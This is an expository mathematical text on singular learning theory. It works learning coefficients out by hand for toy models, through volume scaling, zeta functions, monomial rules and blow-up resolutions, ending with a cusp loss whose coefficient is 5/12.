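# Learning coefficients worked out by hand: toy models that teach singular learning theory and test its estimators

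## Learning coefficients and why exact ones are rare

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian learning in models where different parameter settings can produce exactly the same distribution. This is ordinarily the case in neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models. The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, a positive rational number that sets the complexity penalty in Bayesian model comparison and the rate at which prediction error falls as data accumulate. In a classical model with d parameters, λ equals d/2. In a singular model, λ is usually smaller, and working out its exact value for one family of models has often taken a research paper.

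Sumio Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient, which *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) traces to Watanabe's papers from 1999 to 2001. Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, contains the theorems that later work relies on. Algebraic geometers call the same number the real log canonical threshold. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single parameter, and people now estimate this local version for large networks.

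### A model, a truth and a prior

A model is a family of distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a closed and bounded region W of d-dimensional space. The true distribution q(x) generates the data. The prior φ(w) is a probability density on W that expresses how plausible each parameter is before seeing any data. The learning coefficient λ depends on the model, the true distribution and the prior, as *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) stresses, so the phrase "the learning coefficient of this network" is incomplete unless the true distribution is also specified.

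The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model measures how badly the parameter w fits:

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x|w) ] dx.

K is never negative, and it is zero exactly where p(x|w) and q(x) agree. The true parameters are those with K(w) = 0. The worked cases all assume that at least one exists, which means the model can represent q(x) exactly.

For a normal distribution with unknown mean μ, variance 1 and true mean 0, K(μ) = μ²/2, a parabola with one zero. This model is regular, which means that each distribution comes from only one parameter value and the Fisher information matrix is invertible. At a true parameter, the Fisher matrix is the matrix of second derivatives of K, here the single number 1.

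Now take a regression in which y equals abx plus standard normal noise, so the slope is the product of the parameters a and b. Let the true slope be 0 and scale the inputs so that x² averages 1. Then K(a, b) = a²b²/2, and the true parameters are all the points on the two coordinate axes. The Fisher matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 at every parameter, and at the origin all four entries are zero. The model fails both requirements for regularity, so it is singular. It is still singular if the true slope is a nonzero number c, because every point on the hyperbola ab = c gives the same regression line.

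The failure matters because classical large-sample theory approximates K by a quadratic function around a single best parameter and integrates the resulting Gaussian. The teaching text *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* derives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the standard formula for comparing models, in this way. The derivation divides by the determinant of the Fisher matrix, which is zero in a singular model.

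### Three definitions of the same number

The most visual definition counts nearly true parameters. Let V(ε) be the prior volume of the region where K(w) ≤ ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, a whole number between 1 and d, is its multiplicity. For the normal mean, K ≤ ε is the interval |μ| ≤ √(2ε), so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(1/2), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. In a regular model with d parameters the region is an ellipsoid whose width in every direction scales as √ε, and its volume therefore scales as ε^(d/2). Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sets this beside the loss a²b², where the region hugs two crossing axes and λ stays at 1/2 with m = 2. A small λ means that good parameters are plentiful. Lau and colleagues translate the exponent into bits: when m = 1, halving an already small tolerance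 ε costs λ further bits to specify the region.

Hand calculation usually goes through the zeta function,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

The integral converges when the real part of z is positive, and it extends to the whole complex plane except for isolated poles, which are all negative rational numbers. The largest pole is −λ and its order is m. For the normal mean with a uniform prior on [−1, 1], the integral equals 2^(−z)/(2z + 1). Its only pole is a simple one at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1, which agrees with the volume calculation.

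Statisticians care about λ because of the free energy. For a sample X₁, …, Xₙ this is

Fₙ = −log ∫ p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) φ(w) dw,

minus the logarithm of the probability that model and prior together assign to the data. Watanabe proved that

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability,

where nSₙ is the score that the true distribution itself would earn on the sample. With λ = d/2 and m = 1 this is the BIC's penalty of half a log n per parameter. The same λ governs prediction: the expected divergence from the truth to the Bayesian predictive distribution is λ/n to leading order, and this is where the name "learning coefficient" comes from.

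Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, explains why the three recipes agree. Let v(t) = V′(t), the rate at which prior volume grows with the tolerance t. The zeta function is the integral of t^z v(t), a Mellin transform. Removing the sample's randomness from the free energy integral gives the integral of e^(−nK(w)) φ(w), which equals the integral of e^(−nt) v(t), a Laplace transform. If v(t) behaves like t^(λ−1) near zero, the Mellin transform contains the term 1/(z + λ), and the Laplace transform decays like n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ log n. Each factor of log(1/t) in v(t) raises the order of the pole by one and multiplies the Laplace integral by log n.

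To reintroduce the randomness, Watanabe's theorem requires the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio to stay below a constant multiple of K. Lau and colleagues note that this condition holds automatically when the model can represent the true distribution.

In Lin's example, the data are a three-by-three table of 132 schizophrenic patients, and the model is a mixture with nine parameters. The exact log marginal likelihood is −273.19. The BIC, with λ = 9/2, gives −280.80, while the correct coefficient, 7/2, gives −275.92. A gap of 2.7 remains because the expansion leaves out a bounded term. Since λ depends on the true distribution, Lin had to choose one and used the maximum likelihood fit, a choice Lin calls simplistic.

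### Local and global values

Any of the three definitions gives the local learning coefficient λ(w*) and a local multiplicity when the parameters are restricted to a small ball around a point w*. Once the ball is small enough, shrinking it further doesn't change either value. Lau and colleagues allow w* to be any local minimum of the loss and measure K relative to K(w*), which is zero when w* is a true parameter.

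The global coefficient is the smallest local one over the set of true parameters. If several points share this smallest λ, the global multiplicity is the largest among them. Levine describes how the posterior therefore shifts its weight towards the neighbourhoods with the smallest local λ as n grows.

Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, gives a two-parameter model in which the local learning coefficient varies among the true parameters. The data are ba² plus Gaussian noise, and (a, b) lies in the square [−1, 1]². If the true value of ba² is 0, K is a constant times a⁴b², and the true parameters are again the two axes. Near (1, 0), a⁴ is almost constant, so K behaves like b² and the local coefficient is 1/2. Near (0, 1), K behaves like a⁴ and the local coefficient is 1/4, which is also the global value. With the same model and prior, if the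 true value is instead any nonzero number that ba² can reach inside the square, λ is 1/2, twice its value when the true value is 0.

### What holds in general

For a positive prior, λ is at most d/2. If some parameters are free, meaning that K stays at zero as they vary near a true parameter, then λ is at most half the number of parameters that are not free. Kurumadani (2024) cites this form of the bound in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*.

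The rank r of the Fisher matrix at a true parameter in the interior of W confines the local coefficient from both sides:

r/2 ≤ λ(w*) ≤ (d + r)/4.

The bounds follow from a change of coordinates near w* that turns K into a sum of r squares plus a remainder involving only the other d − r coordinates. Contributions to the learning coefficient from separate sets of coordinates add, and the squares contribute r/2. The remainder contributes at least zero, which gives the lower bound. Because the remainder is non-negative and has no quadratic part, it starts at degree four or higher, so it contributes at most 1/4 for each of its coordinates. Lin proves the upper bound with Newton polyhedra. Graziani tightens it for polynomial networks, whose activation functions are powers, by removing the network's symmetries before counting d.

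The two bounds can be far apart. In Graziani's model, the Fisher matrix at (0, 1) has rank 0, so the bounds on λ are 0 and 1/2, and its actual value is 1/4. At (1, 0) the rank is 1, the bounds are 1/2 and 3/4, and λ is 1/2. The global coefficient is the minimum over all true parameters, so an upper bound at any one of them also bounds it from above, but a lower bound has to hold at every true parameter.

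*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes these fractions as an effective parameter count. A direction in which the loss grows quadratically adds 1/2, a quartic direction adds 1/4 and an unused direction adds nothing. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is zero along both quartic and unused directions, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Adding up directions this way works only when the loss is a sum of terms in separate coordinates. It fails for products such as a²b², which layered networks generate.

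### Conventions

Papers on this subject use conventions that differ by factors of two and by signs. Here λ refers to K, not to its square root. Lin and Graziani work with ideals, which are sets of functions built from a few generators. If the squares of an ideal's generators sum to K, the ideal's threshold is 2λ. For the normal mean, the generator is μ (up to a constant), its threshold is 1, and λ is 1/2. Lin and Graziani also write θ for the multiplicity and K^(−z) in the zeta function, which makes the poles positive without changing the value of λ, the smallest pole.

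Constant factors in K do not affect λ or m, so a²b²/2 and a²b² are interchangeable. More generally, two functions have the same λ and m if each is at most a constant multiple of the other.

Unless the text specifies otherwise, the prior is positive and smooth, so it gives the same λ as a uniform prior. A prior that vanishes at a true parameter can change λ. For the normal mean, a prior density proportional to |μ| makes V(ε) proportional to ε and doubles λ from 1/2 to 1.

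We also assume by default that true parameters lie in the interior of W, because the shape of a boundary can change the threshold. For example, Lin computes the threshold of xy² at the origin in two wedges. It is 2/3 in the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y and 1/2 in the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x.

### Why exact values are rare

When K is a product of powers of single coordinates, λ follows from elementary integrals. Almost every other K first needs a resolution of singularities, a change of variables that turns K into such a product near each point. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a resolution always exists, but Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, call computing one explicitly "notoriously difficult and generally impractical". Lin found that existing resolution software could not handle statistical problems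 of realistic size. Another difficulty is that K is often not a polynomial. The global coefficient is also a minimum over the whole set of true parameters, and Lin treats finding the point that attains it as a separate hard problem.

Some singular models avoid this difficulty. Graziani shows that if the derivative of the map from parameters to functions has its full rank k at every true parameter, then λ = k/2 and m = 1. The slope model with a nonzero true slope meets this condition with k = 1. The difficulty arises where the rank drops, which in neural networks tends to happen in the interesting cases where a smaller network could already represent the true function.

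Researchers have therefore found exact learning coefficients one model family at a time. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues list results for certain mixtures, three-layer networks, restricted Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks, deep linear networks and, in 2025, factor analysis. Kurumadani adds reduced-rank regression and says that a broadly applicable method "remains elusive". In August 2026 Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues published what they describe as the first deterministic algorithm that handles every polynomial K, but only with two parameters. For three-layer networks in general, only upper bounds are known.

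### What a known value is good for

One use of exact learning coefficients is practice for students. In the exercise set *Singular learning theory*, students find where the Fisher matrix of a reparameterised normal distribution loses rank and then compute the learning coefficient by hand. A student who knows the right answer can tell when their own is wrong and look for the faulty step.

Exact coefficients also provide reference values for methods that do not prove their answers. Samplers estimate λ for networks far beyond hand calculation, and the most direct way to test them is against an exact value. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues ran one standard sampler, at a single choice of settings, on small networks they had solved exactly, and whenever it returned an estimate, the estimate was too low. Exact values can also test theoretical bounds. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients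 of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an earlier bound is far above the known value in some cases, while the paper's own formula reproduces the known local coefficients for networks with one input.

Stated values of λ have different kinds of support, which matters when two values disagree. Direct integration is a complete proof that a reader can redo in a few lines. A change of variables is also a proof if it covers every region of the new coordinates, but it is easy to miss one. Newton polyhedra give a value from the exponents in K alone, which is exact under a nondegeneracy condition and otherwise only an upper bound. For the larger families, the support is a published theorem that most users cite without rederiving. Numerical integration of V(ε) can show that an exponent is wrong, but it cannot prove a value, and a logarithm is hard to distinguish from a slightly different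 power at any ε a computer can reach. Sampling experiments are the weakest support, and if their results disagree with a proven value, that is evidence of a fault in the sampler.

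## Monomial losses computed by direct integration

The simplest exact values need only the integrals of a first calculus course.

### One parameter, two labellings

For a normal distribution with mean w, variance 1 and true mean 0, K = w²/2 and λ = 1/2. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, get the same value from the zeta function, but their printed integral contains an error. They integrate w^(2z) across zero from −1 to 1, which leaves an extra factor of (1 − (−1)^(2z+1))/2. This factor is zero at z = −1/2, so taken literally it cancels the only pole and leaves no learning coefficient. The integrand should be (w²)^z, which is even, so integrating it from 0 to 1 and doubling keeps the pole.

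Now let the mean be w³ instead of w. Every real number is the cube of exactly one real number, so the two models contain the same distributions, and each distribution still comes from a single parameter value. If the true parameter is w₀, then

K(w) = (w³ − w₀³)²/2.

Suppose first that w₀ = 0. Then K = w⁶/2, and K ≤ ε on the interval |w| ≤ (2ε)^(1/6). The length of this interval is proportional to ε^(1/6), so λ = 1/6 and m = 1.

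If w₀ is not 0, the difference of cubes factors as (w − w₀)(w² + ww₀ + w₀²). The second factor is close to 3w₀² when w is close to w₀, so K is approximately (9/2)w₀⁴(w − w₀)². This is a parabola, so λ = 1/2.

The Fisher information of the cubic normal model is 9w⁴, which vanishes only at w = 0. The model is therefore singular even though no two parameters give the same distribution. Liu and Suzuki define regularity for a model paired with a true distribution. They require K to have a single minimiser, in the interior of the parameter space, with a positive definite matrix of second derivatives there. The cubic normal model is regular by that definition for every true distribution except the one with mean 0.

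Relabelling the same distributions can change λ, even though Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse. The inverse here is the cube root, whose slope is infinite at 0, so their result doesn't apply at 0, the point where λ changes.

A uniform prior on w is equivalent to a prior on the mean μ = w³ with density proportional to |μ|^(−2/3), which is infinite at μ = 0. The cubic model is thus the ordinary normal model with a prior that gives much more weight to means near 0. When the true mean is 0, this prior lowers the expected prediction error to 1/(6n) to leading order, a third of the ordinary model's 1/(2n).

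The jump from 1/6 to 1/2 exists only in the limit as the tolerance ε goes to 0. At a fixed ε, the interval where K ≤ ε runs between the cube roots of w₀³ − √(2ε) and w₀³ + √(2ε). For ε = 0.01, its length is 1.042 both when w₀ = 0 and when w₀ = 0.1. The two cases separate only once √(2ε) is smaller than |w₀|³, which for w₀ = 0.1 means ε below 5 × 10⁻⁷. With n observations, the relevant tolerance is of order 1/n, so a model whose true parameter is near a singular one behaves like the singular model until n is large. For w₀ = 0.1, λ = 1/2 is a good description only when n is well beyond two million.

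Lau and colleagues give a more extreme one-parameter example, a regression on the function

w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1.

If the truth is f₂, the true parameter is w = 0, K is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. If the truth is f₁, the true parameter is w = 1. Near that point 1 − w⁸ is about 8(1 − w), so K is quadratic and λ = 1/2. Both true parameters are endpoints of the interval, but in one dimension this only halves the length of the region and does not change the exponent. If f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table, the function with the shorter description has the larger λ. Lau and colleagues use the example to distinguish complexity relative to a model, which λ measures, from the complexity of the task.

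### A slope that is a product

A second parameter can leave the learning coefficient unchanged. Let the mean of a normal distribution be a + b, with true mean 0 and (a, b) in the square [−1, 1]². Up to a constant factor, K = (a + b)². The region where K ≤ ε is a diagonal strip with area 4√ε − ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1, as in the one-parameter model. The Fisher matrix is singular everywhere, but only because changing a and b while keeping a + b fixed does not change the distribution. Taking a + b as a coordinate removes this redundancy.

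The regression with slope ab and true slope 0 has no such coordinate near the origin. Its K is proportional to a²b², so if we drop the constant, K ≤ ε is equivalent to |ab| ≤ √ε. This region has the same area in each of the square's four quadrants, so we only need to find its area in the quadrant where a and b run from 0 to 1.

- For a between 0 and √ε, every b up to 1 satisfies ab ≤ √ε. This part has area √ε.
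- For a between √ε and 1, b can go up to √ε/a. The area is the integral of √ε/a, which is √ε log(1/√ε), or ½√ε log(1/ε).

Adding the two parts and multiplying by four gives the exact area,

4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

As ε goes to zero, the term 2√ε log(1/ε) dominates. The power of ε is 1/2 and the logarithm appears to the first power, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The logarithm comes from the way the region narrows along each axis. Each time a doubles between √ε and 1, the region gets half as wide over a stretch twice as long, so every doubling adds the same area, √ε log 2. The number of doublings grows like log(1/ε). At ε = 10⁻⁴ the area is 0.224, against 0.040 for the strip in the a + b model, although λ is 1/2 for both. The leading term is still only 4.6 times the next term at this ε, which is how a logarithm distorts a numerical fit of the exponent.

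The zeta function gives the same answer faster. With a uniform prior on the square, the integral of (a²b²)^z splits into one integral over a and one over b, each equal to 1/(2z + 1). Their product, 1/(2z + 1)², has a double pole at z = −1/2.

Near a point (a₀, 0) with a₀ ≠ 0, K is about a₀²b², which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. All the true parameters therefore have the same local coefficient, and the global multiplicity of 2 comes from the origin alone. When the true slope is nonzero, λ is still 1/2 but m is 1, which changes the free energy. For a million observations, the free energy penalty λ log n − (m − 1) log log n is 6.9 when the true slope is nonzero and 4.3 when it is zero, ignoring bounded terms. For a regular model with two parameters, it would be 13.8.

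### The rule for any monomial

The same calculation works for any number of parameters and any even powers. Let

K(w) = w₁^(2k₁) ⋯ w_d^(2k_d),

and let the density of the prior be proportional to |w₁|^(h₁) ⋯ |w_d|^(h_d). A uniform prior has every hⱼ equal to 0. Nonzero values matter mainly because a change of variables multiplies the density by a Jacobian determinant, and this often vanishes on a coordinate axis.

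On the box where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, the zeta integral is a product of one-dimensional integrals. The integral for wⱼ is

∫₀¹ wⱼ^(2kⱼz + hⱼ) dwⱼ = 1/(2kⱼz + hⱼ + 1).

It has a simple pole at z = −(hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) if kⱼ is positive, and no pole if kⱼ = 0, since K then doesn't depend on wⱼ. The largest pole of the whole product sets λ, so

λ = the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over the coordinates with kⱼ > 0.

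If m coordinates share the smallest value, their simple poles multiply into a pole of order m, and m is the multiplicity. The remaining parts of a box around the origin are mirror images, so they contribute the same poles. Both Lin and Sergeant-Perthuis et al. write the exponent in K as a single number instead of 2kⱼ, so their formulas have no 2 in the denominator.

The volume law follows from elementary probability. Suppose each wⱼ is drawn independently from [0, 1] with density proportional to wⱼ^(hⱼ). Then −log wⱼ has an exponential distribution with rate hⱼ + 1, and multiplying it by 2kⱼ changes the rate to (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). The sum of these variables is −log K, so V(ε) is the probability that the sum is at least log(1/ε). For large t, the variables with the smallest rate, λ, determine how the tail of the sum decays. If m variables share that rate, the probability that the sum is at least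 t is approximately c t^(m−1) e^(−λt). Setting t = log(1/ε) gives c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1). *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) also uses simple probabilistic tools instead of the Mellin transform, and its argument covers the marginal likelihood, including the randomness of the sample.

In practice, the monomial in K is usually multiplied by a positive function, or the prior is smooth and positive but not constant. On a small closed box, both the function and the prior stay between two positive constants, so they don't change λ or m. Lin handles a smooth prior within the zeta function by replacing the prior with a Taylor polynomial, integrating the polynomial's terms exactly and checking that the remainder produces no pole closer to zero.

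The derivation is a complete proof for any loss already in normal crossing form. For other losses it relies on Hironaka's theorem, which is far harder to prove.

Take w₁²w₂⁴, a loss that Lau and colleagues use to illustrate volume scaling. With a uniform prior the two candidates are 1/2 from w₁ and 1/4 from w₂, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The area can confirm it. In the quadrant where both coordinates run from 0 to 1, K ≤ ε means w₁ ≤ √ε/w₂². This allows every w₁ as long as w₂ is below ε^(1/4), and integrating √ε/w₂² over the rest adds ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2). The area over the whole square [−1, 1]² is therefore

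8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2).

Both candidates appear as exponents of ε, and the term with the smaller exponent dominates as ε shrinks. This is the loss in Graziani's model with mean ba² and true value 0.

A density factor can change which coordinate determines λ. If the prior density is proportional to |w₂|, the candidate from w₂ rises from 1/4 to 2/4 and ties with the candidate from w₁, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If the density is proportional to w₂², the candidate from w₂ becomes 3/4, so w₁ alone gives λ = 1/2 with m = 1. The highest power in K is therefore enough to determine λ only if every hⱼ is 0.

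More coordinates can also tie without changing λ. In a regression whose slope is the product of L parameters, with true slope 0, K is proportional to the square of that product. Every coordinate gives the candidate 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = L. A regular model with L parameters would have λ = L/2.

### Two true parameters with different values

The rule applies near one point at a time, and a model can have several true parameters with different local coefficients. Consider a normal distribution with variance 1, mean (w + 1)(w − 1)² and true mean 0, for w between −2 and 2. Up to a constant factor,

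K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴,

which is zero at w = −1 and at w = 1.

Near w = −1, the factor (w − 1)⁴ is close to 16, so K is about 16(w + 1)². The local coefficient is 1/2, and the part of the region K ≤ ε near this point has length about ½ε^(1/2). Near w = 1, the factor (w + 1)² is close to 4, so K is about 4(w − 1)⁴. The local coefficient is 1/4, and the corresponding length is about √2 ε^(1/4).

For small ε the whole region consists of these two intervals, so with a uniform prior V(ε) is proportional to

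√2 ε^(1/4) + ½ε^(1/2).

The first term dominates as ε → 0. About 97% of the total length lies around w = 1 at ε = 10⁻⁴, and 99.6% does at ε = 10⁻⁸. The global learning coefficient is therefore 1/4, the smaller of the two local values.

Both parameters give the same distribution, so they fit any dataset equally well. But the posterior odds in favour of the neighbourhood of w = 1 grow in proportion to n^(1/4), the ratio of n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2).

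Lin's proof that the global coefficient is always the minimum is similar. A closed and bounded parameter space can be covered by finitely many small neighbourhoods, and the zeta function is the sum of their contributions. Each contribution is the integral of a non-negative function, so the leading poles cannot cancel, and the pole nearest to zero remains in the sum.

Two separate points with the same λ do not raise the multiplicity. For K = (w + 1)²(w − 1)², the volumes around −1 and 1 are both proportional to √ε, so adding them changes only the constant, and m = 1. A logarithm arises when tied factors vanish at the same point, as a and b do at the origin in the slope model.

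### Sums over separate variables

Suppose K is a sum K₁(u) + K₂(v), where u and v are separate groups of parameters, and take a uniform prior. Then e^(−nK) is a product, and its integral splits into an integral over u times an integral over v. Each decays like n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) with its own λ and m. Multiplying the two adds the exponents:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1.

Lin proves the corresponding rule for ideals.

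For w₁² + w₂⁴, the two terms contribute 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. The substitution w₁ = ε^(1/2)u, w₂ = ε^(1/4)v confirms this without taking the limit ε → 0. It turns the condition w₁² + w₂⁴ ≤ ε into u² + v⁴ ≤ 1, which describes a region whose area does not depend on ε. The area of the original region is ε^(3/4) times that constant. On the square [−1, 1]², this holds exactly for every ε up to 1.

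The product of the same two terms, w₁²w₂⁴, has λ = 1/4. The product is small when either coordinate is small, whereas the sum is small only when both are. More generally, when K is a product K₁(u)K₂(v), the zeta functions multiply, so the coefficient of the product is the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂, with the multiplicity of that factor. If λ₁ = λ₂, the multiplicities add.

We can combine the two rules for a regression on two uncorrelated inputs whose slopes, ab and cd, both have true value 0. K is proportional to a²b² + c²d². Each term has coefficient 1/2 and multiplicity 2, so the model has λ = 1 and m = 3. A regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2 and m = 1.

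The sum rule fails if the terms share a parameter. Suppose the slopes are ab and ac instead, so that K is proportional to a²b² + a²c². Each term alone has coefficient 1/2, so the sum rule would wrongly give λ = 1. Factoring out a² gives a²(b² + c²), a product over separate variables. The factor a² has coefficient 1/2 and b² + c² has coefficient 1, so λ is the smaller of the two, 1/2, and m = 1.

Factoring does not always separate the variables. If the slopes are ab and a², K is proportional to a²b² + a⁴ = a²(a² + b²). Both factors contain a, so neither rule applies, and finding λ requires new coordinates.

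## Changing variables when the loss is not a monomial

We can turn the loss a²(a² + b²) into a monomial times a factor that is never zero by describing most points (a, b) with a and the ratio b/a, and the rest with b and a/b. By Hironaka's theorem, every analytic loss (one that equals its power series near each point) has a change of variables that does this.

### Hironaka's theorem

Let K be analytic near a true parameter w₀ and not identically zero there. Then there exist a neighbourhood W of w₀, a d-dimensional space M covered by coordinate charts, and an analytic map g from M onto W with three properties.

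- Away from the zeros of K, g is one-to-one and its inverse is also analytic.
- The map is proper: the points that g sends into a closed and bounded set themselves form a closed and bounded set.
- Around each point of M where K(g(u)) = 0, there are coordinates u₁, …, u_d in which K(g(u)) is a positive function times u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant of g is a positive function times |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|.

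The first property lets us substitute w = g(u) in the zeta function. The map may collapse whole curves to a point, but only over the zeros of K, which have no volume. The second property means finitely many charts are enough. The third puts each chart in the form the monomial rule covers, so every coordinate with kⱼ > 0 contributes a candidate (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). The local λ is the smallest candidate in any chart over w₀, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain it at a single point.

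A prior that vanishes at a true parameter also affects the hⱼ. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, therefore states the theorem for K and the prior together, requiring the product of the prior and the Jacobian to become a monomial times a positive function. Jeffreys' prior, for example, is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix and is zero at singularities. Watanabe notes that it makes λ at least d/2 in a singular model. For the normal distribution with mean w³, Jeffreys' prior is proportional to w² and K to w⁶, so λ is (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2, compared with 1/6 under a uniform prior.

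A loss has infinitely many resolutions, and all of them give the same λ and m. A finite sequence of blow-ups always produces one, but the theorem gives no useful bound on its length. In *Effective resolution of singularities*, Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues (2025) derive explicit bounds on the size of a resolution over the complex numbers and similar fields. In n-dimensional projective space, their algorithm can use up to n + 3 levels of nested recursion, and the dimension contributes far more to the bound than the polynomials' degree. They also cite an implementation that ran into "super-exponential growth of exponents". These are worst-case bounds, and an individual loss may need only one or two steps.

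### Blow-ups and their charts

A blow-up of the plane at the origin replaces the origin with the set of lines through it. *Distribution of Flux Vacua around Singular Points in Calabi-Yau Moduli Space*, a string theory paper with a worked example in an appendix, defines the blow-up by an equation whose solutions are pairs consisting of a point and a line through the origin that contains the point. Every point other than the origin lies on exactly one such line, so the blow-up leaves those points unchanged. The origin lies on every line through the origin, so it becomes a curve of pairs, called the exceptional curve.

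Two charts cover the result. The first sets a = u and b = uv, so v is the slope of the line. It misses only the vertical line, which the second chart includes by setting a = uv and b = u. In both charts the exceptional curve is u = 0, and the Jacobian determinant is u up to sign.

For K = a² + b², the first chart gives

K = u²(1 + v²), with Jacobian u.

The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so only u gives a candidate for λ. Its exponent is 2 in K and 1 in the Jacobian, so the candidate is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The second chart gives the same expression by symmetry. Therefore λ = 1 and m = 1, as expected for a regular model with two parameters. The substitution resembles polar coordinates, where the factor r in the area element r dr dθ corresponds to the factor u in the Jacobian.

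We can now compute λ and m for a²(a² + b²). Both charts have Jacobian u. The first turns the loss into u⁴(1 + v²), which gives the candidate λ = 2/4 = 1/2. The second turns it into u⁴v²(1 + v²), where u gives the candidate 2/4 = 1/2 and v also gives 1/2. Since u and v both vanish at the origin of this chart, λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The first chart alone would have given the correct λ but m = 1.

With more parameters, we can blow up any subspace where c of the coordinates vanish. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) gives the c charts. Chart i multiplies each of the other c − 1 coordinates in the group by wᵢ and leaves wᵢ and the coordinates outside the group unchanged. Each multiplied coordinate contributes one factor of wᵢ to the Jacobian, so the Jacobian is wᵢ^(c−1). In this chart, w₁² + ⋯ + w_c² becomes wᵢ² times a positive factor, which together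 with the Jacobian gives λ = c/2.

The last example also shows that real and complex thresholds can differ. For K = a² + b² + c², the first chart gives u²(1 + v² + w²) with Jacobian u², so λ = 3/2. Over the complex numbers, 1 + v² + w² has zeros, which contribute the smaller candidate 1. Aoyagi (2025) warns about this difference in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, since most of the algebraic geometry literature treats the complex case, where the threshold of a single function never exceeds 1.

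### A cusp of true parameters

Let y = (b² − a³)x plus standard normal noise, with true slope 0. Then K is proportional to (b² − a³)², and the true parameters form the curve b² = a³. Its two branches meet at the origin in a sharp point, called a cusp.

The function f = b² − a³ has partial derivatives −3a² and 2b, which are both zero only at the origin. Near any other true parameter, f can serve as a coordinate and K is proportional to f², so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. At the origin the Fisher matrix is zero, so the general bounds only place λ between 0 and 1/2.

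The following steps use the same sequence of three blow-ups as the string theory paper. In each chart that needs no further work, v is the new ratio.

**First blow-up, at a = b = 0.** In the chart a = bv,

f = b²(1 − bv³), with Jacobian b.

The bracket is close to 1 near the exceptional curve b = 0, so this chart is finished. K contains b⁴, and the candidate is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. In the chart b = as,

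f = a²(s² − a), with Jacobian a.

The exceptional curve E₁ is now a = 0, and the transformed cusp is the parabola a = s². The parabola is smooth but tangent to E₁ at a = s = 0, so f is not a monomial in any coordinates there. At every other point of E₁ the bracketed factor is nonzero, and the candidate is again 1/2.

**Second blow-up, at a = s = 0.** In the chart s = av,

f = a³(av² − 1), with Jacobian a².

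One factor a in the Jacobian comes from the first blow-up and the other from the second. The new exceptional curve E₂ is a = 0, and its candidate is (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2. In the chart a = st,

f = s³t²(s − t), with Jacobian s²t.

Here E₂ is s = 0, E₁ is t = 0, and the parabola has become the line s = t. The three lines cross at a single point. A monomial in two coordinates can vanish on at most two lines, so this point needs another blow-up.

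**Third blow-up, at s = t = 0.** In the chart t = sv,

f = s⁶v²(1 − v), with Jacobian s⁴v.

The last exceptional curve, E₃, is s = 0. It meets E₁ at v = 0 and the transformed cusp at v = 1, and these are now two separate crossings. Near v = 1, we can use 1 − v as a coordinate in place of v. In the chart s = tv,

f = t⁶v³(v − 1), with Jacobian t⁴v².

Here E₃ is t = 0, and it meets E₂ at v = 0. Every point now has coordinates in which f is a monomial times a nonzero factor, so the resolution is complete.

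| Curve | Order of b² − a³ | Order of K | Order of the Jacobian | Candidate for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2/4 = 1/2 |
| E₂ | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3/6 = 1/2 |
| E₃ | 6 | 12 | 4 | 5/12 |
| The cusp itself | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The smallest candidate is 5/12, and only E₃ attains it, so λ = 5/12 and m = 1. The lecture slides *Singular learning theory* list the same pair for this loss. If the true slope is nonzero, the true parameters do not include the origin, and λ is 1/2.

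In the decisive chart, the substitutions combine to give a = s²v and b = s³v, so a reader can check the chart without repeating the three steps. These formulas give b² − a³ = s⁶v² − s⁶v³ and a Jacobian determinant of −s⁴v.

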